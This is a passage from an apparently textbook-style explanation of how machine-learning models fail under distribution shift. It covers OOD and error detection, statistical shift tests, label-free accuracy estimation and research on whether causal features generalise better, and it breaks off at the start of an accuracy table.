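Undetected OOD inputs don't always cause harm. In one test by Li and colleagues, a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another failed to flag more than 90% of the examples from a different dataset, SNLI, as OOD. But SNLI poses the same task with the same labels, so the model may have answered most of those examples correctly.

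Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a gate should stop wrong predictions, and that whether an input is unfamiliar is a poor guide to whether the prediction is wrong. They asked how many errors would remain if out-of-distribution (OOD) detection were perfect. They used three datasets of small images, each with nine OOD sets. Three sets contained classes the network had never seen, three contained altered images (brighter, blurred or pixelated), and three contained images with tiny changes designed to fool the network. They tested two network designs on every set, which gave 54 scenarios. Because they knew where every image came from, they could simulate a detector that flagged all the OOD images and nothing else.

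On unseen classes, where every prediction is wrong, a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. The errors it missed were on familiar pictures. On altered pictures, it caught a smaller share of the errors and also flagged many correct predictions. For example, one network was right about 93.7% of the original pictures and 55.2% of heavily brightened ones. With equal numbers of each, perfect OOD detection would catch 88% of the network's errors, but more than half of the predictions it flagged would be correct.

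These figures depend heavily on how many inputs are OOD. If only 1% of inputs came from unseen classes and the network misclassified 6.3% of the rest, the perfect detector would catch 14% of all errors. In ordinary use, a model may make most of its mistakes on inputs like those it was trained on.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors, and the ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch OOD inputs or the network's errors. One detector draws boxes around the features of the training cases and flags anything outside. It caught the largest share of the network's errors but did not stand out on OOD inputs. The researchers also improved a simple version of this detector by leaving out training cases that the network had got wrong. It then caught 77% of errors, up from 75%, and the share of its flags that were right barely changed.

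### Tuning abstention to errors

A developer who wants to stop errors can set the threshold by counting the model's errors at different confidence levels. Suppose a model makes 80 errors on 1,000 labelled cases. The developer sorts the cases by MSP and finds 45 errors among the 900 most confident predictions, 24 among the top 800 and 14 among the top 700. If the hospital tolerates an error rate of 3%, the gate can pass the top 800 and send the other 200, which include 56 of the model's errors, to a doctor. If the doctor gets 20 of those 200 cases wrong, total errors fall from 80 to 44.

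The share of cases that pass is called coverage, and the error rate among them is called risk. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommend comparing gates by their average risk over all thresholds. This measure counts undetected errors, whatever their cause, and accounts for the effect some detection methods have on the model itself. On a standard image dataset, one method they tested ranked errors better than another, but the second method's network made fewer errors to begin with and let fewer through overall.

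They tested more than a dozen scores on ordinary test data, corrupted pictures, new subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. None of the more elaborate methods beat the softmax scores across the whole range. Scores designed for OOD detection were best only for pictures far removed from the task, such as everyday photographs given to a network that reads house numbers. Even there the gain was small. With one network, the average risk was 4.9% for the Mahalanobis distance and 5.3% for the MSP. On tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, the MSP did clearly better, with an average risk of 6.3% compared with 9.5% for the Mahalanobis distance.

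This seems to contradict the intensive-care results, in which the MSP was often worse than chance, but the tests differ in their inputs and in what they count as success. A changed scanner or a new subtype makes some cases harder, and the MSP tends to fall on hard cases. Multiplying a value by a thousand puts the input far outside the data the network was fitted to, where the network's confidence means little. A hospital could therefore use a range check or a distance score to catch corrupted records, and the MSP to hand over doubtful cases. If each check falsely flags 5% of ordinary inputs, the two together could flag as much as 10%.

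Jaeger and colleagues also found that very confident predictions can round to exactly 1, so the gate can no longer rank them. In one network, storing the predictions at the standard 32-bit precision instead of 64-bit lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.949 to 0.859. A buyer who receives only whole percentages from a proprietary model loses still more precision.

If the probabilities are well calibrated, the costs alone can set the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that an error costs 20 times as much as a doctor's review. Accepting a prediction with confidence p then costs, on average, 20(1 − p) times as much as a review, so the system should send every case with a confidence below 95% to a doctor.

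Both ways of tuning need labelled cases, and the result holds only for the distribution those cases came from. For the network with an average risk of 6.3% at the new hospital, the same score gave an average risk of about 0.01% on tissue images from the training hospitals. A threshold that kept errors within a tolerance on those images could let through far more errors at the new hospital, without flagging anything unusual.

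## Detecting shift in a data stream and estimating accuracy without labels

A gate that scores inputs one at a time can miss a change in their mix. If the share of patients over 80 doubles, a model's average error may rise sharply even though every patient resembles someone in the training data. A hospital can catch such changes by comparing a whole batch, such as this month's X-rays, with a reference batch from a period when staff had confirmed that the model worked. A shift test is a statistical test of whether two batches come from the same distribution. The test doesn't require outcomes, so a bank can run it long before learning which borrowers will default.

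### Three ways to compare batches

The simplest tests check one feature at a time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 40% of the reference patients were under 60 but only 30% of this month's were, the gap at that age would be 0.10. The tester then calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the largest one observed if nothing had changed. The tester raises an alarm if the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 5%.

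With 20 independent features each tested at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so a feature triggers an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Testing features separately also misses changes in how they are related. If tall patients used to be heavy and are now light, but the overall distributions of height and weight stay the same, neither test will detect the change.

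Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases. The tester chooses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are, such as

κ(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ),

which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the reference batch, plus the average within the new batch, minus twice the average between them. With invented averages of 0.60, 0.62 and 0.50, it is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.22. If the batches came from the same distribution, it would be close to zero. To see how large a value chance could produce, the tester pools the cases, splits them at random into two new batches, recalculates the MMD and repeats this many times.

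The third approach is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The tester labels the reference cases 0 and an equal number of new cases 1, shuffles them, fits a classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If nothing has changed, the expected accuracy is 50%. With 1,000 test cases, an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. The accuracy also indicates how large the difference is, and the cases the classifier most confidently identifies as new help show what changed. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) proves that such a test is equivalent to an MMD test with a particular kernel, a measure of similarity that the classifier in effect learns from the data.

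In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared these approaches on two sets of small images altered with noise, rotations and other changes. The best method overall applied Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, with the Bonferroni correction, to the class probabilities of the model already in use. It detected 47% of the simulated shifts from 100 new images, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. The classifier trained to tell old images from new detected 21%, 51% and 67% at the same sample sizes. The buyer of an opaque model can use the best method because it requires only the model's outputs, but it misses any change that leaves the distribution of those outputs the same.

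### Why a significant shift can be harmless

A p-value depends on the number of cases as well as the size of the difference. For a classifier that can tell old from new with a true accuracy of ½ + ε, Lopez-Paz and Oquab give the approximate probability of a significant result on n test cases as

Φ((ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2) / √(¼ − ε²)),

where α is the significance level and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the batches differ so little that the classifier is right 51% of the time. At the 5% level, the probability of an alarm is 16% with 1,000 test cases, 64% with 10,000 and almost 100% with 100,000. A large hospital group would therefore raise an alarm over a difference that a small clinic would usually miss, and neither would know whether it affects the model's errors.

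Rabanser and colleagues found a highly significant shift (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰) between the training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set, but the researchers judged this harmless to the model. In another experiment, they compared photographs of objects taken from one side with photographs taken from the other. The test detected the shift, but the model's accuracy did not fall.

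A harmful concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged, for example when all cat and dog labels are swapped. The tester should report the size of a difference as well as its p-value, and treat an alarm as a reason to measure the model's errors.

### Checking every week

Repeated testing produces false alarms even if each test is sound. A hospital that runs an independent test every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It could divide the 5% among 52 tests, but it would have to fix the number of tests in advance, and each test would be less likely to detect a real shift.

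An anytime-valid test lets the hospital check as often as it likes. The tester turns each new observation or batch into an e-value, a number that is never negative and that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. It works like the return on a fair bet. Multiplying the e-values gives the bettor's wealth after t rounds,

M_t = e₁ × e₂ × … × e_t.

By Ville's inequality, if nothing has changed, the probability that this product ever exceeds 1/α is at most α. A tester who raises an alarm when the product passes 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

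*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) applies this to a correction proposed in advance. In an invented example, a model gives every patient on a ward a 10% probability of sepsis, but the doctors expect sicker patients than before and propose 20%. Each patient who develops sepsis multiplies the product by 0.20/0.10 = 2, and each who does not multiplies it by 0.80/0.90 = 0.89. If the true rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is 1. If 20 of the first 100 patients develop sepsis, the product reaches about 85, which supports the correction. If only 10 do, it falls to about 0.03.

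Choi also estimates how long confirmation will take if the correction is right. The expected wait is roughly log(1/α)/γ observations, where γ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the corrected and original predictions. In the example, the wait is about 67 patients. The doctors must choose the correction before seeing the outcomes they test it on. A positive result means that 20% predicts better than 10%, but the best figure might be 17%. If the original model was already poorly calibrated, the test may confirm a correction when nothing has shifted.

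Choi's test ignores patients whose outcomes are still unknown. Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, use them as well. In each round the tester fits a model to a few newly labelled cases, predicts the outcomes of a batch of unlabelled ones and summarises those predictions as a positive number, K₀. Repeating this on M datasets drawn from the old distribution gives K₁ to K_M, and the e-value is

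e = (M + 1)K₀ / (K₀ + K₁ + … + K_M).

In an invented example where 99 old datasets have an average K of 10 and the new dataset has a K of 30, the e-value is 2.9. After three such rounds, the product of the e-values would be 25.

The limit on false alarms holds even if the predictions are inaccurate, but false alarms become more likely if the tester knows the old distribution only approximately. Many kinds of change could raise the product, so interpreting an alarm requires an assumption. If P(X|Y) has stayed fixed, the alarm indicates a change in how common the outcome is. If P(X) has stayed fixed, it indicates a change in P(Y|X). A new scanner could violate both assumptions, and the hospital might then conclude that a disease had become more common when only the images had changed. Both methods need some labelled outcomes, so neither can replace a shift test while every outcome is still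 unknown.

### Estimating the error rate from a change of mix

After detecting a shift, a hospital will want to know the model's current error rate. In an invented example, a model makes errors on 5% of younger patients and 15% of older ones. The reference batch contains 800 younger and 200 older patients with known outcomes, so the model makes 40 + 30 = 70 errors, or 7%. This month, half the patients are older, and the hospital doesn't have outcomes for any of this month's patients yet.

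Importance weighting is the reweighting used earlier in stress tests, but with the mix of patients who have actually arrived in place of a hypothetical one. Each reference case counts Q(x)/P(x) times, where P(x) and Q(x) are the shares of such cases in the reference and new batches. The weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for younger patients and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for older ones. The weighted number of errors is

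40 × 0.625 + 30 × 2.5 = 100,

so the estimated error rate is 10%. This is correct if the error rate within each group has not changed.

When there are too many features to divide patients into groups by hand, the tester can get the weights from a classifier trained to tell old cases from new ones. If the two batches are the same size, a case with an 80% probability of being new gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

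Importance weighting assumes covariate shift. It also requires the reference batch to include every kind of case found in the new one. Suppose the error rate among older patients has risen from 15% to 25%, perhaps because a new treatment has changed how their blood test results relate to the disease. The true error rate is then 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 25% = 15%, but the estimate is still 10% because it uses the old rate for older patients. The unlabelled data could be exactly the same whether or not the error rate had risen, so collecting more would not reveal the mistake.

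### Working backwards from the model's alarms

If the tester assumes label shift instead, the model's own alarms can reveal how common the outcome has become. Suppose the second of the two clinics in the earlier example does not know its disease rate, q, but sees the model flag 135 of 1,000 patients. Under label shift the model still has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so

0.135 = 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q),

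which gives q = 5%. The estimated error rate is then 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 10% = 10.5%.

Lipton and colleagues' method solves the equivalent equations for any number of classes. It works poorly if the model can barely tell the classes apart. If sensitivity were only 15% and specificity were unchanged, an error of one percentage point in the share of patients flagged would change the estimate of q by 20 percentage points.

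The 135 flags are compatible with both label shift and covariate shift, so the clinic cannot tell from them which assumption is right. If it assumes covariate shift and treats the model's flag as the only input, it would expect the same disease rates as at the first clinic, 47% among flagged patients and 2.4% among the others. This gives an error rate of 9.2%. If it assumes label shift, it would expect only 30% of flagged patients to have the disease.

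Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without further assumptions, full knowledge of the training distribution and the distribution of new inputs is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on those inputs. The assumptions must leave only one possible P(Y|X) in the target distribution, so no method can work under every kind of shift.

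### Estimates based on confidence

Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. The simplest uses the average maximum softmax probability, which is right only if the model is calibrated on the new data. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which sets a threshold so that the share of reference cases below it equals the known error rate. If the model makes 70 errors on 1,000 reference cases, the threshold lies just above the 70th lowest confidence. If 12% of the new cases then fall below it, the estimated error rate is 12%. On their image and text benchmarks, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

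ATC assumes that the share of predictions below its confidence threshold will match the error rate on the new data, as it did on the old data. This assumption fails if unfamiliar inputs make the model more confident, as grossly corrupted values did in the intensive-care records. ATC's estimate of the error rate could then fall even though the true rate had risen.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, try to depend less on the tested model by adding an outside one. Their method, Fused Reference Alignment Prediction (FRAP), uses a general model such as CLIP, trained on a wide range of images with captions. It first rescales CLIP's probabilities to make them comparable with the tested model's. It then averages the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model, and measures how well the tested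 model agrees with the average:

s = Σ_j p_j r_j,

where p_j is the tested model's probability for class j and r_j is the average. If the tested model gives "cat" 90% and CLIP gives "dog" 70%, s is 0.61. If both give "cat" 90%, it is 0.82. FRAP then sets a threshold on s in the same way as ATC.

Across 18 test sets from ten image benchmarks, FRAP's estimates differed from the true error rate by an average of 6.53 percentage points, compared with 6.72 for the next best method, 8.45 for ATC and 13.76 for importance weighting. FRAP was the most accurate method on only six of the test sets. On MNIST it was off by 12.42 points, while simple average confidence was off by 1.97. Replacing CLIP's predictions with random ones raised FRAP's average difference only to 8.10 points, so CLIP's knowledge accounts for only part of FRAP's advantage over most of the other methods.

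An estimate that is typically off by six or seven percentage points is of little use to a hospital that tolerates a 3% error rate. FRAP still assumes covariate shift, and it needs an outside model that contains some information about the task. The researchers tested it only on images, so a bank with tables of loan records can't rely on it yet.

### Separating changes in people from faults in the data

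In tabular data, an apparent change in the population may be a fault in the software that prepares the data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. If subscribers listen less, more of them are likely to leave. But the inputs shift in a similar way if the software fails to match subscribers to their listening records and enters zeros for people who listen as much as before.

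The researchers simulated both changes and estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct. When subscribers really became less active, importance weighting was off by 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change in performance. When the records failed to match, importance weighting was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change, because it treated the missing activity as genuine and overestimated how many of these people would leave.

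Their proposed method reproduces both kinds of change on labelled reference data. For example, if the software's logs show that a quarter of the matches now fail, the tester deletes the same information from a quarter of the reference records. The tester then reweights the reference records using features that the fault did not affect, runs the model and counts its errors. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, when simulated faults removed data.

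| Data | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Reproducing both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift (12 tasks) | 3.38 | 2.55 | 1.70 |
| Music subscribers leaving | 13.45 | 4.87 | 2.95 |
| Loan default | 6.71 | 1.80 | 1.46 |

For the F1 score on loan default, assuming no change was slightly more accurate than using the method. Leest and colleagues also assumed in these experiments that someone had correctly identified every fault. When they left some of four simultaneous faults unidentified, the estimates became less accurate. In a 12-week simulation with the music service, the method missed a sharp deterioration in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. The researchers could not establish the cause, which was not one of the simulated faults.

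### Dividing a loss into its causes

Even a modest number of new labels lets the tester investigate why performance fell. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the change in error into three parts. Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's error rates for cases of type x in the training and target distributions. Error rates can be compared only for types of case that occur in both, so the researchers define a shared distribution S, which gives each type a weight proportional to

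P(x)Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x)).

Writing E_S for an average over S, and similarly for P and Q, the change in error is

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The first part is large if difficult but familiar cases have become more common. The second measures changes in P(Y|X), and the third is large if the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in training.

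In the invented example, the error rate rose from 7% to 15% as the share of older patients grew and the model became less accurate for them. The shared distribution is 68% younger and 32% older patients. The three parts of the increase are 1.2, 3.2 and 3.7 points, which add up to 8 apart from rounding. Of the total, 4.8 points are attributed to the change in the mix of patients and 3.2 to the model's lower accuracy for older patients.

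However, the division depends on whether the analyst changes the mix or the error rate first. Changing the mix first would attribute 3 points to the mix and 5 to the error rate. Cai and colleagues report that different definitions of the shared distribution led to similar conclusions in their experiments, but analysts should not rely on the exact shares to settle a close decision.

They tried the method on models that use American census data to predict whether a person has a job. A model trained in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the loss to a change in P(Y|X). The researchers had deliberately left out education, which differs between the two states. Adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, though the model was still not trained on any Maryland data.

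In two further experiments, they trained models on samples with too many young people. When the sample contained nobody over 25, most of the loss came from unfamiliar cases, and collecting data on all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. When older people were present but scarce, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. In both cases, the remedy suggested by the diagnosis worked, although the researchers had created the problems themselves.

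### Responding to an alarm

The staff should check the data pipeline first, because a fault there may be quick to repair and would distort any estimate based on the inputs. They can compare the rate of missing values, the units, the age of each table and the software versions with those of the reference batch. The most obvious fault may not be the one that harms predictions most. In week 6 of the music-service simulation, many subscriber profiles failed to load, but fixing this would have improved predictions only slightly, and less than correcting a changed list of payment codes.

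If the pipeline is sound, or if an alarm persists after repairs, the staff should label a small sample of new cases. Rabanser and colleagues suggest starting with the cases that a classifier most confidently identifies as new, because large errors on those cases can indicate that the shift is harmful. Those cases are not typical, so the staff also need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate. In the invented example, they might draw 100 patients at random from each age group. Finding 25 errors among the older patients would give a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 33%, enough to show that the model's error rate for that group has risen above 15%.

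| What the labelled sample shows | Response |
|---|---|
| Errors are within the tolerance | Keep the model and update the reference batch |
| Ranking is still good, but the probabilities are wrong | Recalibrate and reset the decision threshold |
| Difficult but familiar cases are more common | Retrain on reweighted existing data |
| P(Y\|X) has changed, or new kinds of case have appeared | Collect new labels or features and retrain |
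| Errors are concentrated in a group that staff can identify | Restrict use to the other cases |
| Errors exceed the tolerance and no remedy is ready | Withdraw the model |

Recalibration requires the fewest labels because it adjusts only one or two numbers. The buyer of a proprietary model can often recalibrate it without the supplier but can rarely retrain it, and a retrained model needs new tests.

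Some organisations cannot label a sample quickly. The online shop had to wait a year for its outcomes, and no expert could have supplied them sooner. Such a shop can use the model only for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as which customers receive a discount email. The hospital in the invented example has more options. If it tolerates an error rate of 8%, it can keep using the model for younger patients, for whom its error rate is still 5%, and send older patients' cases to a doctor until a retrained model passes a test on newly labelled older patients.

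## Whether causal predictors hold up better in new settings

Shift tests and new labels reveal a problem only after conditions have changed. Some researchers hope to prevent the problem by building models from the causes of the outcome. If smoking damages lungs in the same way everywhere, smoking history should help to predict lung disease in any country. A chest tube is an effect of a collapsed lung, but it is present only if a doctor has inserted it, so a model that relies on it can miss untreated patients. A proxy is correlated with the outcome without causing it or resulting from it. For example, people who live on an expensive street may tend to be healthy, but that can change when different people move in.

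This idea is easiest to apply to tables of records, because an expert can sort the columns into causes and effects. It is harder to apply to images. Pneumonia changes how an X-ray looks, so a model that detects pneumonia from X-rays has to rely on effects. Its developers can at best try to separate stable effects, such as shadows in the lung, from unstable ones, such as medical tubes.

### An example with one cause and one effect

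In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. An invented example has the graph X₁ → Y → X₂, with

Y = X₁ + N and X₂ = cY + M,

where X₁ and the noise terms N and M are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. X₁ might be a patient's exposure to a virus, Y the severity of the illness and X₂ the amount of treatment. The number c describes how treatment depends on severity. At the training hospital, c = 1. Elsewhere it could be 0, if every patient gets the same treatment, or −1, if the sickest patients get the least because doctors expect them to die.

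A model that uses X₁ alone predicts that Y equals X₁. It misses by N, so its mean squared error is 1 at every hospital. With both features, the best prediction at the training hospital is (X₁ + X₂)/2, because X₁ and X₂ each differ from Y by noise with variance 1. At a hospital with a different c, this prediction misses by

Y − (X₁ + X₂)/2 = ½(1 − c)X₁ + (1 − ½c)N − ½M.

The three terms are independent, so the mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients:

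¼(1 − c)² + (1 − ½c)² + ¼ = 1.5 − 1.5c + 0.5c².

| c | X₁ alone | Both features, fitted at c = 1 | Both features, refitted locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 (training) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The fuller model has the lower error when c lies between (3 − √5)/2 and (3 + √5)/2, or about 0.38 and 2.62. The link between severity and treatment could therefore lose 60% of its strength and the fuller model would still predict better than X₁ alone. The fuller model is worse if the link disappears and much worse if it reverses. A hospital with enough labelled cases could refit the model, and at c = −1 the amount of treatment would then be as informative as it was in training.

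The model that uses X₁ alone has a constant error only if exposure affects severity in the same way everywhere. Suppose that c stays at 1 but Y = bX₁ + N, with b = 1 in training. The error is then 1 + (b − 1)² for X₁ alone and ½ + ¼(b − 1)² for both features. If a vaccine makes exposure harmless, so that b = 0, the errors are 2 and 0.75. The model with both features has the lower error for every value of b, because the amount of treatment still depends on how ill the patient is.

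### Finding causes by comparing settings

An invariant predictor uses features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every setting under consideration. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this property into a way of finding causes. They assume that some set S of features satisfies

Yᵉ = g(X_Sᵉ, εᵉ)

in every setting e. The function g and the distribution of the noise ε stay the same, and the noise is independent of the features in S, but the features themselves may change in any way. The direct causes of Y, taken together, satisfy this condition if nothing changes how Y responds to them and no hidden variable affects both them and Y. A set that leaves out a direct cause may not.

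Invariant causal prediction tests every possible set of features and rejects those whose relation to the outcome differs significantly between settings. It returns the features that appear in all the remaining sets. If its assumptions hold, researchers can limit the probability of returning a feature that isn't a cause to a level they choose in advance, such as 5%, without knowing what differs between the settings.

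The method often returns no features. Suppose the data in the invented example come from two hospitals, one with c = 1 and one with c = 0. The method rejects the sets {X₂} and {X₁, X₂}. It accepts {X₁}, but also the empty set, because Y has the same distribution at both hospitals. No feature belongs to both accepted sets, so the method identifies no causes. If exposure also varied more at one hospital, severity would vary more there too, and the method would reject the empty set and return X₁.

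Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with experiments in which biologists switched off genes. The activity of one gene varied more in these experiments than in untouched cells, although the biologists had not switched it off. Once the researchers accounted for the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant, so the second gene is a plausible cause of the first gene's activity. But a non-significant difference is weak evidence that a relation is the same in both settings, especially in a small sample.

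### Transporting a result with a causal graph

A developer who knows the causal graph can work out which relations should still hold in a new setting. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, studied this for treatment effects. They call an effect transportable if researchers can calculate it for a new population from experiments in the old one and observations in the new one. They write P(y | do(x)) for the probability of outcome y when someone sets X to x. This can differ from P(y | x), the frequency of y among people who happen to have X equal to x.

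Researchers represent the differences between the two populations in a selection diagram, a causal graph with extra marks. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) explains that these marks stand for unobserved factors that could make the populations differ. Researchers then use a set of rules called the do-calculus to determine whether the effect is transportable.

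Two of the diagrams in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) show why the marks matter. In one, the populations differ in age. In an invented version, a treatment raises recovery by 20 percentage points in younger patients and 10 in older ones. A trial in which half the patients are older finds an average effect of 15 points. If 80% of patients in the new population are older, the effect there is

0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12 points.

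In the other diagram, the two populations have the same ages, but a recorded feature depends on age differently. Suppose the records show only whether a patient has grey hair, and the new population has more grey-haired patients because fewer patients dye their hair. The effect is still 15 points, and reweighting the trial by hair colour would make the estimate worse. The hair data could look the same if the new patients were older, so the researchers need to know which explanation is correct.

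Such effects matter most when a prediction will change the treatment, but the diagrams also apply to ordinary prediction. A set of features gives an invariant predictor if the differences between populations marked on the diagram provide no further information about the outcome once the features' values are known. In the earlier example, with a mark on X₂, X₁ alone gives an invariant predictor, but X₁ and X₂ together do not.

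Pearl and Bareinboim stress that observational data alone cannot supply the causal assumptions in a diagram. They complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A diagram at least lets a reviewer see and dispute the assumptions, as a written operational design domain does.

### What happened on real data

Researchers have also tried to make training itself favour invariant relations. Ordinary training pools the data from all settings and minimises the average error. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead looks for internal features for which the same final classifier is best in every setting. Risk extrapolation (REx) adds a penalty when the error differs between settings. In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods of this kind on image datasets, using a test suite called DomainBed. None systematically beat ordinary training, according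 to Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*

Nastl and Hardt directly tested how the choice of features affects performance in new settings. They used 16 prediction tasks on tabular data, 14 of them from the TableShift benchmark, and sorted the features using published research and a doctor's advice. They classed a feature as causal only if it almost certainly affected the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome affected the feature. A wider "arguably causal" set added features that might be causes, even if they might also be effects. Anti-causal features were those that the outcome almost certainly affected.

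For diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet were arguably causal. They affect the risk of diabetes, but people also change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal.

In all 16 tasks, models trained on every feature had the highest accuracy in-distribution and out-of-distribution, allowing for the margins of error. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy between settings than models trained on only the causal features. In the five tasks with anti-causal features, adding these to the causal ones improved out-of-distribution accuracy. IRM, REx and similar methods did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

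The comparison with strictly causal features is uneven. In each of two intensive-care tasks, only 5 of 7,491 features counted as causal, and in seven of the 16 tasks the causal models did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone. The comparison with arguably causal features is fairer. In 15 tasks, models using these features had a loss of accuracy in new settings that was indistinguishable from the loss for models using all features. The remaining features therefore made the models somewhat more accurate without measurably changing how much accuracy they lost in new settings.

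Automatic searches for causes did not help. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it. Another algorithm classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly a result. Nastl and Hardt also drew 500 random sets of features for each task, and almost none did significantly better than the full set. The exceptions were all in the task of predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, and they all left out the skill that the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause of the outcome.

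Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the worst-case theory. If the features can change without limit but the outcome's mechanism stays fixed, a model built on all the direct causes has the smallest possible worst-case error. In the invented example, putting any fixed nonzero weight on X₂ makes the error grow without limit as c rises or falls, whereas the error from using X₁ alone never exceeds 1. But real hospitals and American states rarely differ that much. Causes also do not always have the same effect everywhere. Smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

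### Why the fuller models did better

One reply is that the features labelled causal were not stable. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the three datasets where causal models had fallen furthest behind. Several causal features, such as place of birth and race in predicting income, had some of the largest changes in their relation to the outcome. Many non-causal features had changed little or not at all, so a model that used them had more stable information.

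Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt had either misclassified features or missed hidden confounders, variables that affect both a feature and the outcome. Another possible explanation is that the relation between one cause and the outcome changed because another cause did. This can happen even when every feature is classified correctly, because invariance applies to the full set of direct causes. These explanations are of little use to a developer, because an expert who lists the causes of an outcome still doesn't know whether the list is complete. Machlanski and colleagues also note that an accurately recorded effect may predict better than a poorly measured cause.

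Causal features do predict better when the shift is severe enough. Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, simulated models that predict lung cancer from smoking, diet and lung volume. Lung volume was a common effect of other variables, so including it distorted the estimated effect of smoking. Models with all three predictors were more accurate on data like the training data, but models with only smoking and diet were more accurate in a simulated trial whose design had removed the link between lung volume and smoking. The simulation shows that such a reversal can happen, but the researchers chose the shift that would produce it.

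*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025; presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations) attributes the problem to hidden confounders that differ between settings. A state's economic policy, for instance, may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. If nobody records the policy, the relation between income and food stamps will differ from state to state. Features that don't cause the outcome may still carry information about the policy, and so improve the prediction. In a simulation, the outcome rose with a feature in every setting, but a line fitted to the pooled data sloped downwards. Adding a proxy for the hidden confounder reduced the error.

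To look for this pattern in the TableShift data, Reddy and colleagues expanded the feature set from causal to arguably causal to all features. They measured how much information the features gave about the outcome within each setting, and how much the setting added once the features were known, which is a measure of concept shift. Their sign consistency score is the share of comparisons in which a quantity moved in the helpful direction (up for the first, down for the second) when accuracy improved. For boosted decision trees, the score was 0.89 for both quantities. Adding features usually seemed to reduce concept shift.

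This evidence is weaker than the score suggests. Adding features to a set cannot reduce its information about the outcome, so some consistency is automatic. The concept-shift estimates also look wrong, because the quantity cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome, but Reddy and colleagues report values between 1.88 and 2.13 for seven of their eight datasets. Even if the estimates were right, finding several kinds of shift at once would not prove hidden confounding, since the outcome's own mechanism could change along with the inputs. Boosted trees may also do well for other reasons, such as how they handle missing variables and select features, which *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026) mentions.

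The accuracy figures in *When Shift Happens* are more useful because they show how small the difference in accuracy is between using the arguably causal features and using the full set. The table gives average out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy in per cent. Group DRO is a training method that minimises the error in the worst-performing group.

| Training method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
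|---|---|---|---|
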